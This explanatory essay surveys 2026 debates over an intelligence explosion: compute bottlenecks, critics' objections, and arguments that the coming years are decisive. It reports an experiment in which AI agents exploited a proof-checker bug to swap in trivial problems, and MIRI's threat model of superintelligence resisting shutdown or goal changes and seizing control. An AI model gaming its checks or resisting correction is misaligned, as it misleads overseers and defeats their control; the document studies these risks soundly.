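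The study can't show which version is right. It has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on σ inconclusive.

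More recent evidence gives some support to substitution. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5 got more out of its compute when it spent longer thinking, including when it had to keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Thinking can therefore replace some experiments, at least in these tests. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic also counts against a σ of zero, unless the company previously had more compute than its researchers could use. Neither result shows what would happen with a thousand times as much labour.

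AI companies could learn more about how researchers and compute affect progress by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Tadepalli's model covers only how far AI can replace human thinking, not experiments, so a severe shortage of experiment compute would make an intelligence explosion less likely than his simulations imply. A lack of training compute could also cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms work well only in very large models, an AI company with a fixed number of chips will eventually be unable to use what its AI researchers discover.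 Many improvements also require training a new model, and a large training run can take months, so a company could hardly make full use of a doubling every 11 days.

These limits are less severe if AI also increases the supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) describes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on chips. Both would relieve the compute bottleneck, but designing and manufacturing chips takes far longer than changing code.

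### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

AI could reach superintelligence even if r is below 1, because recursive improvement is only one of four paths that Genewein and colleagues describe. The paths can run in parallel, and progress on one could help the others.

The most predictable path is scaling, in which companies keep building larger models with more compute and data. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be 1,000 times greater after three years. Companies could then run millions of AIs at high speed, even if no single AI were cleverer than a typical person. Genewein and colleagues think the main question is whether this growth can continue long enough.

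New methods could matter more than scale. Today's models learn little after training and still struggle with very long tasks. Researchers may fix these problems by extending current methods, or someone may discover a different way to build AI. Nobody can forecast such a discovery, which makes every timeline more uncertain.

On the third path, superintelligence comes from a group of AIs, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, and the group could add members by starting more copies. However, human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical AIs would gain from working together.

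Besides rewriting code, AI can recursively improve by producing better training data, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself. Groups of AIs could also specialise, do the same work with less compute, and use the compute they save to run more AIs.

Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles that could slow these paths, along with what might overcome them.

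| Obstacle | Why it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | Companies run out of good text for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Lack of resources | Money, chips or electricity can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient AI |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
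| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy discoveries | Many more AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning directly from the world, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough | AI that writes and grades tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

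They don't claim to know which of these obstacles will be serious. A lack of money or electricity would mostly slow scaling, and would slow progress from better algorithms much less.

Research gets harder as a field advances, and r measures this effect. Keeping computer chips improving at their past rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They add that this helps only with the thinking, not with experiments.

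The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could develop general relativity. In 2026 AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about quantum computing. The proof shows that AI can make difficult discoveries, but people had already defined the concepts in the conjecture.

The evaluation problem already occurs. In one experiment, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If a company used such a checker to decide which AI to build next, it could select AIs that cheat while its measurements showed rapid progress.

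### From superintelligence to physical change

Superintelligence could exist for months or years before it transforms the physical world. It might design a better chip in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build the factory to make it. Genewein and colleagues also point out that chemical reactions take time and that nobody can simulate a complex organism accurately enough to replace every experiment. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than human scientists, but it would still need some. They say even a system far above human level would not be certain to cure ageing.

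Suppose a country has a million robots and uses them to build more. Reaching a billion takes about ten doublings, the same number as in the software example. If the robots and their factories double every year, this takes ten years. If a superintelligence cuts the doubling time to three months, the total falls to two and a half years. The doubling time depends on mines, power stations and machine tools as well as on intelligence.

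People and institutions may also be slow to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, the survey is a weak guide to the effects of superintelligence, which could do entire jobs and help companies reorganise around it. This argument assumes that AI's skill at research carries over to other work, which some critics doubt.

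Some physical effects would take longer than others. An army needs factories to replace its tanks and aircraft, but it already depends on computers for communications, logistics and intelligence. A superintelligence could attack or improve those systems without building anything. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress could give one company or government far greater capabilities than any other. Some of that advantage could take effect before new factories open.

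Slow construction therefore doesn't guarantee more time to decide who controls AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control before the robot factories spread.

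## Why do critics doubt that superintelligence is near?

Most critics who follow AI closely accept that machines could one day surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, but doubt that this will happen in the next few years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls this position responsible scepticism. He thinks its best arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will advance, and that none is decisive. If superintelligence is fifteen years away rather than impossible, people still need to prepare for it, but they have more time.

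Williams first argues that predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history requires extraordinary evidence. But careful people have been wrong before because of the same instinct. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

More specific objections are harder to dismiss. Someone who expects superintelligence by about 2028 has to believe that AI caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, that this speedup will lead to further speedups, and that AI that is good at AI research will soon be good at everything else. Critics have disputed all three beliefs.

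### Did AI cause the speedup?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but by 22 November was much less comfortable with the usual explanation (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*).

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks it very likely that experiment compute grew faster than its old trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that doubling the growth of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help. He expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labour does.

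METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, still credited AI with most of the acceleration. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how well METR accounted for the compute used in experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI was useful, then AI also indirectly caused some of the acceleration that came from those chips. But whether the acceleration came directly from AI or from more chips still matters for forecasts, because a company can start more copies of an AI researcher whenever it has chips to run them on, while it has to pay for new chips and wait for them.

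Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as Anthropic's staff report. In his earlier analysis he had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times faster, which in Greenblatt's model is enough to speed up overall progress about 1.6-fold. He then asked what a company should be willing to give up for such a gain. His figures fit a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Under that rule, a sevenfold speedup is worth as much as 49 times as many people:

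share of researchers worth giving up = 1 − 1/7² ≈ 98%

Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. In Greenblatt's model, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing that AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, giving up 40% of headcount implies a speedup of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. That would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

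The survey compares the best AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli himself expects that the true gain was somewhat larger. Still, his objection to the staff polls is good. A person who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing.

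He also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as a reason for doubt. If AI's help with research decided which company leads, the companies with the best internal models should be widening their lead. But DeepMind looked far behind six months earlier, and its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon have since caught up on public benchmarks. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, which makes this weaker evidence than the survey.

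### Delegated tasks and human attention

In September, Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, responded to the chart behind Anthropic's claim that Claude leads over a quarter of the company's research. He objected that people were conflating several things. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate every task without automating the process that connects them. Even automating that process might not speed up progress, and faster progress might not sustain itself.

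Narayanan points to software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, which some people had expected to make programmers obsolete. According to Narayanan, these teams release software moderately faster but still need people, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects the same pattern in research, with AI taking over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

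He also warns that measuring productivity can mislead. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models may end up with similar ideas.

Anthropic's own data support him on the human bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before.

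Wilmers and colleagues found that, despite the bottleneck, employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and that individual employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools. METR's report, published about six weeks after Narayanan's note, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how much work the company had delegated. That weakens his claim that automation may not speed up progress, at least for work with a clear goal.

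Narayanan's claim about the human bottleneck is more convincing as a description of today than as a forecast. A company can let its agents continue without waiting for anyone to read their work. Narayanan wants people to remain a bottleneck because it helps them stay in control, but a company that fears losing a race may decide not to wait for human review.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. His argument is about how soon AI will change society, and AI could surpass experts well before it replaces them.

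### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he thinks the key question is whether even fully automated research would lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose researchers improve AI by ten points on some scale, and the better AI then speeds up research. If this feedback loop is just strong enough to sustain itself, each gain leads to another of the same size, and progress continues without extra people or chips. At a fifth of that strength, the ten points lead to two more, then another 0.4, and the total never exceeds 12.5. At a tenth, the total never exceeds about 11.1.

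Naam argues that the loop is weak partly because real research is harder than benchmarks. The economist Noah Smith summarises the rest of Naam's case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the last, and faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam had also seen no sign that progress was accelerating.

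METR reported such a sign less than six weeks later, so Naam's last point no longer holds, at least for Anthropic. But the case for diminishing returns does not depend on that point. Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated while each unit of progress became more expensive. A company can make faster progress for a while by spending more, even if its discoveries are getting harder to make.

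The size of the shortfall depends mostly on how much AI helps researchers. The table compares different productivity gains with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% rise in research effort for each point on Epoch AI's index. Each gain is assumed to have come while models improved by 16 points.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain per index point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
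|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, the figure Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey | 1.7% | About 9 times |
| 4-fold, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 9% | About 1.7 times |
| 10-fold, Cotra's guess for October | 15% | Already strong enough |

Naam's estimate of 5–10 times corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. The gains in the table come from different companies and periods, so the table can't show who is right. Naam is far too pessimistic about the loop if Anthropic's staff are correct, but about right if OpenAI's survey is accurate.

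Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to runaway growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth becomes infinitely fast only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinitely fast. Naam, too, expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology.

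### Better engineering or a different kind of AI?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects companies to automate much of their research without producing superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at getting large numbers of chips to work together. This progress is easy to measure, for example by how much text each chip processes per second or what each answer costs. AI agents can keep improving those numbers until they approach the limits of the hardware.

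Lambert even considers it reasonable to expect that within two to three years AI will automate research on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for the kind of model that exists now. This would make models much cheaper and experiments much easier for companies, but it might not produce any economically valuable superhuman ability outside mathematics and coding.

Lambert's distinction between engineering and research is less clear than it seems. A company that halves the cost of training can train a larger model for the same money, and larger models have often been better at many things. His conclusion therefore holds only if today's models have some weakness that neither scale nor efficiency can remove.

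Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, suggests that such a weakness might lie in open-ended science. He took part in a September debate with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. For example, DeepMind once hoped to reach general intelligence through games. Alec Radford instead chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text, and no amount of work on games would have led to that approach.

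Nobody knows whether AI could make a leap like Radford's, or whether another is needed. If current methods are enough, what Lambert predicts for pre-training would bring an intelligence explosion much closer. If they are not, AI could automate most of today's research and then stall for lack of a new idea.

### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks mathematics advanced so quickly because computers can check the answers, which lets AI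 practise thousands of times. AI research is similar, since a company can measure whether a change improves its model.

In August, before Patel's essay, Toby Ord gave a reason to doubt the comparison in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. He points out that machines have been taking over parts of mathematics for a century. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation. Computers took that over, and later much of algebra. Proof may be next, but Ord thinks the most important work is choosing questions and opening new fields.

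Choosing which mathematical questions to work on is hard because there are so many. The number of possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never find the interesting ones by trying them all. New fields are even rarer than interesting statements. Ord says that someone with a stick and some sand could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them. There is no good benchmark for choosing questions or inventing fields, so companies have no obvious way to train AI to do either.

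AI has since proved much more, and not only by searching for counterexamples, which Patel thought it was especially good at. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the model did not need thousands of agents working at once. Naam (2026) also questions, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, whether such swarms will bring dramatic gains, but that doubt matters less if AI can produce results like these without them.

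But people had already posed these problems. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with Claude in November. So the results barely test Ord's claim that AI can't yet find good questions. Other mathematicians expect that to change. Daniel Litt (2026) assumes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject. Ord agrees that AI may reach the parts he values most, perhaps very soon.

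Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so working through random conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas AI companies mainly want a better model and would gladly accept thousands of small improvements that nobody fully understood.

He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredients were already known. AI is good at connecting known ideas with great persistence.

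The two fields also differ in how quickly researchers can check results. A computer can check many proofs quickly, but the only way to find out whether a new design works is to train a model with it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses breakthroughs, such as the transformer, that help only at large scale. An automated researcher with little compute could test such an idea on a small model and wrongly discard it. So Patel is probably right that AI can find many improvements that take little compute to test, but the largest ones may not be among them.

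### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Even if AI takes over AI research, it might not become good at everything else. Tadepalli calls this the most important point in disagreements about superintelligence. People with long timelines often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which automated researchers can't produce by thinking harder. METR's report studied only the automation of AI research, so Tadepalli concludes that someone who already held this view has no reason to give it up.

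It is hard to give AI practice at tasks that have no checkable answer. When a task has one, a company can let a model attempt it thousands of times and reward each success. For a task such as managing a team or editing a film, a person or a program has to judge the result. People are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get high scores from a program without doing the task well.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, including tasks that neither does well. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models, so AI that was superhuman only at research would produce successors with much broader abilities.

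Cindy Wu objected that AI can't improve a score until someone has defined it. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He also argued that learning methods carry over from one field to another. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things.

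These examples show that one method can work in many fields, but it still needs training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other subjects.

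That is a good answer for pre-training, but later stages of training seem to depend more on outsiders. Lambert reports that companies selling practice tasks for AI have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, and that the leading AI companies see a clear return from buying the tasks. Schulman said in the September debate that post-training teams are large because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. AI companies would be unlikely to pay so much for outside work if their own researchers could easily replace it. But AI might learn to do this work too, and Lambert thinks the poor quality of many practice tasks is clearly fixable.

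Christiano and Davidson doubt that a shortage of outside data would make much difference. Christiano told Patel that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Davidson thinks that an intelligence explosion could continue even if AI was brilliant in the laboratory and mediocre elsewhere. If they are right, AI could become dangerous while it was still too poor at many ordinary jobs to count as superintelligence.

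The doubt about transfer is the strongest current objection to a date like 2028. Unlike Naam's objection, it would hold even if Anthropic's speedup were real, lasting and entirely due to AI.

### Ege Erdil's later date

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, mainly because he doubts that better software alone would be enough for an intelligence explosion. In his conversation with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he said AI would have to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that it made something like ten years of progress in six months. It would also have to continue through many tenfold improvements before running out of ideas. Erdil considers this possible but thinks the evidence doesn't justify a high probability.

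Kokotajlo answered that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once research accelerated. That would remove much of the obstacle, but only if research can accelerate while AI still has these weaknesses. The disagreement is over whether automated researchers could make AI learn from less data before the lack of data slowed them down.

Erdil's doubts used to be part of a broader argument. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, compares the change AI would bring to the Industrial Revolution, which took not only extra horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities at about the same time. On this view, very clever AI would likewise be only one of many necessary changes. This is a better argument for a slow economic transformation than for a late arrival of superintelligence.

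### What would show that either side is wrong?

Erdil also expects fast progress, so some impressive results would not be evidence against his view. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, but says it could take until 2028 or 2029.

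| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI caused most of Anthropic's speedup | Progress slows when experiment compute returns to its old growth rate |
| AI helps researchers only modestly (Tadepalli) | Researchers at a leading company would rather lose nine in ten colleagues than their best AI |
| People will remain the bottleneck (Narayanan) | A company removes people from most research decisions and its models improve faster |
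| The feedback loop is far too weak (Naam) | Progress keeps accelerating for a year or more while compute and staff grow at their old rates |
| Automated research won't produce a different kind of model (Lambert) | AI finds a new method that removes a lasting weakness, such as how little models learn after training |
| Skill at AI research will soon spread to other work (Patel) | AI runs nearly all research at a leading company for a year or two but still can't do ordinary office jobs |
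| An intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely (Erdil) | AI surpasses human experts in every field by the end of 2028 |
| AI research will be fully automated by 2029 (Kokotajlo) | People still direct research at the leading companies in 2030, without any deliberate slowdown |

None of these observations would show that superintelligence is impossible. The speakers in the September debate considered why there might still be no intelligence explosion by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel at every benchmark and still fail in the real world. Schulman thought that each new model might still seem astonishing at first and dull after a while, because it lacked judgement. O'Neill feared that progress would require a new kind of AI that existing AI could not invent. People might still overcome all three obstacles after 2036, and Schulman himself expected AI to surpass the best human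 experts at all computer-based work within three to four years.

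## Why do some argue that the coming years are decisive?

A period is decisive if the choices people make during it determine much more of the long-run outcome than choices made before or after it. How soon superintelligence will arrive is a separate question.

Whether the coming years are decisive is a separate question from how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 can think that present choices matter little, because competition between companies and countries might lead to the same result whatever anyone decides, or because people might be able to correct every mistake afterwards. Someone who accepts Erdil's median of 2040 can still think the next few years are decisive, since present choices could matter a great deal even if superintelligence is forty years away. In 1967, for example, before anyone had walked on the Moon, governments signed a treaty under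 which no country can claim territory in space, and it still applies.

### From a century to a closing window

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early argument for this view in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 blog series. He argued that AI able to automate scientific and technological research could arrive this century and soon lead to a radically unfamiliar future, perhaps with digital people and a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He thought that whoever was in charge at the time might shape everything that followed. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

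Karnofsky also argued that the present is already abnormal. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, in about 8,200 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth this fast must therefore end fairly soon by historical standards. That makes the last few centuries unusual, but it doesn't show that this century matters more than the next. Karnofsky ended with a call for vigilance rather than action, because he thought it unclear what most people could usefully do.

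Five years later, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, Sören Mindermann of the University of Cambridge and 20 co-authors asked governments for specific measures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

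Some argue that AI could do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day, so that compute could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's AI, and that OpenAI would use none of its compute to serve customers.

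They calculate from past returns to research effort that progress could be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and estimates of those returns are too uncertain to show that progress would accelerate at all. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, summarised the paper as predicting that such AI "will create" an intelligence explosion. The researchers wrote only that it could, and Olson also notes that they consider it far from certain.

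The group wants governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving and how they divide their research budgets. Auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The group also wants governments to develop ways to limit an intelligence explosion, such as safety requirements for continuing development, caps on how fast AI's capabilities can grow, the ability to pause particular research projects, and tools for checking that other countries keep to an agreement. To prepare society, it suggests emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and rules that keep the government's own AI within the law.

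The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. But legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and the paper warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

Waiting for clearer evidence may not help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts don't agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. New data may not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. CSET therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and recommends preparing now.

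### How can decisiveness be measured?

A simple formula separates the claims that people make about decisive periods:

decisiveness = chance that the choice is still open × how much it changes the outcome × how long the change lasts

Suppose a country is considering a law that would make its military AI refuse illegal orders. The table compares passing the law now with passing it in ten years. The numbers are invented, and improvement is scored from 0 to 100.

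| | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the choice is still open | 90% | 30% |
| Improvement in each year that the law lasts | 10 points | 20 points |
| How long the law lasts | 50 years | 50 years |
| Decisiveness | 450 | 300 |

Legislators would write a better law in ten years because they would understand the technology better, so the choice would matter about 2.2 times as much then if it were still open. But there is a 70% chance that whoever commands the military AI will be able to block the law by then. Allowing for that chance, the choice is 1.5 times as decisive now. The later choice would be more decisive if the chance of its still being open were above 45% instead of 30%.

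The date of superintelligence mainly affects the chance that the choice will still be open in ten years. If superintelligence is forty years away, that chance might be 85%, which would raise the later figure to 850.

A long-lasting effect is not by itself a reason to hurry. If the law would last 5,000 years instead of 50 whenever the country passed it, both results would be a hundred times larger and the comparison would be the same, so the law would be far more important but no more urgent. But if today's law would be obsolete after five years, its result would fall to 45.

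### Irreversibility

The argument from irreversibility is about how long the effects of a choice last.

1. In the coming years, AI or a small group could seize power, or a regime could fix its values in place.
2. Nobody could undo this afterwards.
3. What people do beforehand affects whether it happens.

Therefore, choices made before then could have much longer effects than ordinary political decisions.

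Dictatorships have ended partly because dictators die and partly because they depend on other people. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can change sides. Robots and AI systems that replaced soldiers and police, and were trained to obey one person, would not change sides and could outlast that person. Constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the words exactly, but each generation reinterprets them. A regime could prevent this by copying an AI that interprets its rules.

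Governments might also lock themselves in by agreement. AI could enforce a treaty so strictly that neither side could leave it, even if both came to regret it.

Fast growth could turn a small lead into control. Suppose two countries grow in exactly the same way, but one is a year behind. If their economies double every year, the leader's is always twice as large. If growth speeds up until their economies quadruple in a year, the same one-year lead makes the leader's four times as large.

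The argument depends most on the claim that nobody could undo the result. This is plainly true of extinction but less certain for a regime, because its AI systems might fail, disagree with one another or lose to a rival, and no government has been permanent so far. But a regime wouldn't have to be permanent to matter, since one that lasted 1,000 years would still last 20 times as long as the law in the example.

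### Is human survival at stake?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks the irreversible outcome is likely to be extinction, and makes the case in *The Problem* (2025).

AI won't stop at human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest players. A superintelligence would also pursue its goals persistently, because completing long and difficult tasks requires getting past obstacles. People who tried to switch it off or change its goals would be obstacles too.

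MIRI also argues that developers can't reliably give AI the goals they intend. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they acquired rough substitutes, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which was useful until people invented junk food. Training could likewise produce AI whose goals match its developers' wishes only in familiar situations. Developers usually fix such problems by trial and error, but with superintelligence the first serious error could kill everyone.

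MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That requires great confidence in every step of their argument. If the argument had four independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the conclusion would be only 66% likely. To reach 90%, each step would need to be about 97% likely. The steps are probably related, so this calculation may exaggerate the doubt. Still, many people who take the danger seriously give lower figures. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, though on another occasion he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

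The main question is whether people can learn to control superintelligence by working with weaker AI. MIRI thinks many of the problems won't appear until AI is so capable that people can't safely make mistakes. Christiano is slightly more hopeful. He told Patel that better ways of grading AI's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. That could work only if AI is good enough at alignment research while people can still trust its answers.

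Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe. But in September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

MIRI calls the present decisive because it believes that a strong enough policy response could prevent human extinction. Its estimate of the risk applies to superintelligence built with roughly today's knowledge, so a later arrival would lower the risk if researchers used the extra time well.

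### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think alignment is only one of many hard problems that would arrive almost together.

1. AI could bring a century of technological progress within about ten years.
2. New technology forces people to make decisions that are hard to reverse.
3. People and institutions would not make those decisions ten times faster.

Therefore, people would make an unusual number of lasting decisions in a few years, with little time for each.

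To show what much faster progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than one hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

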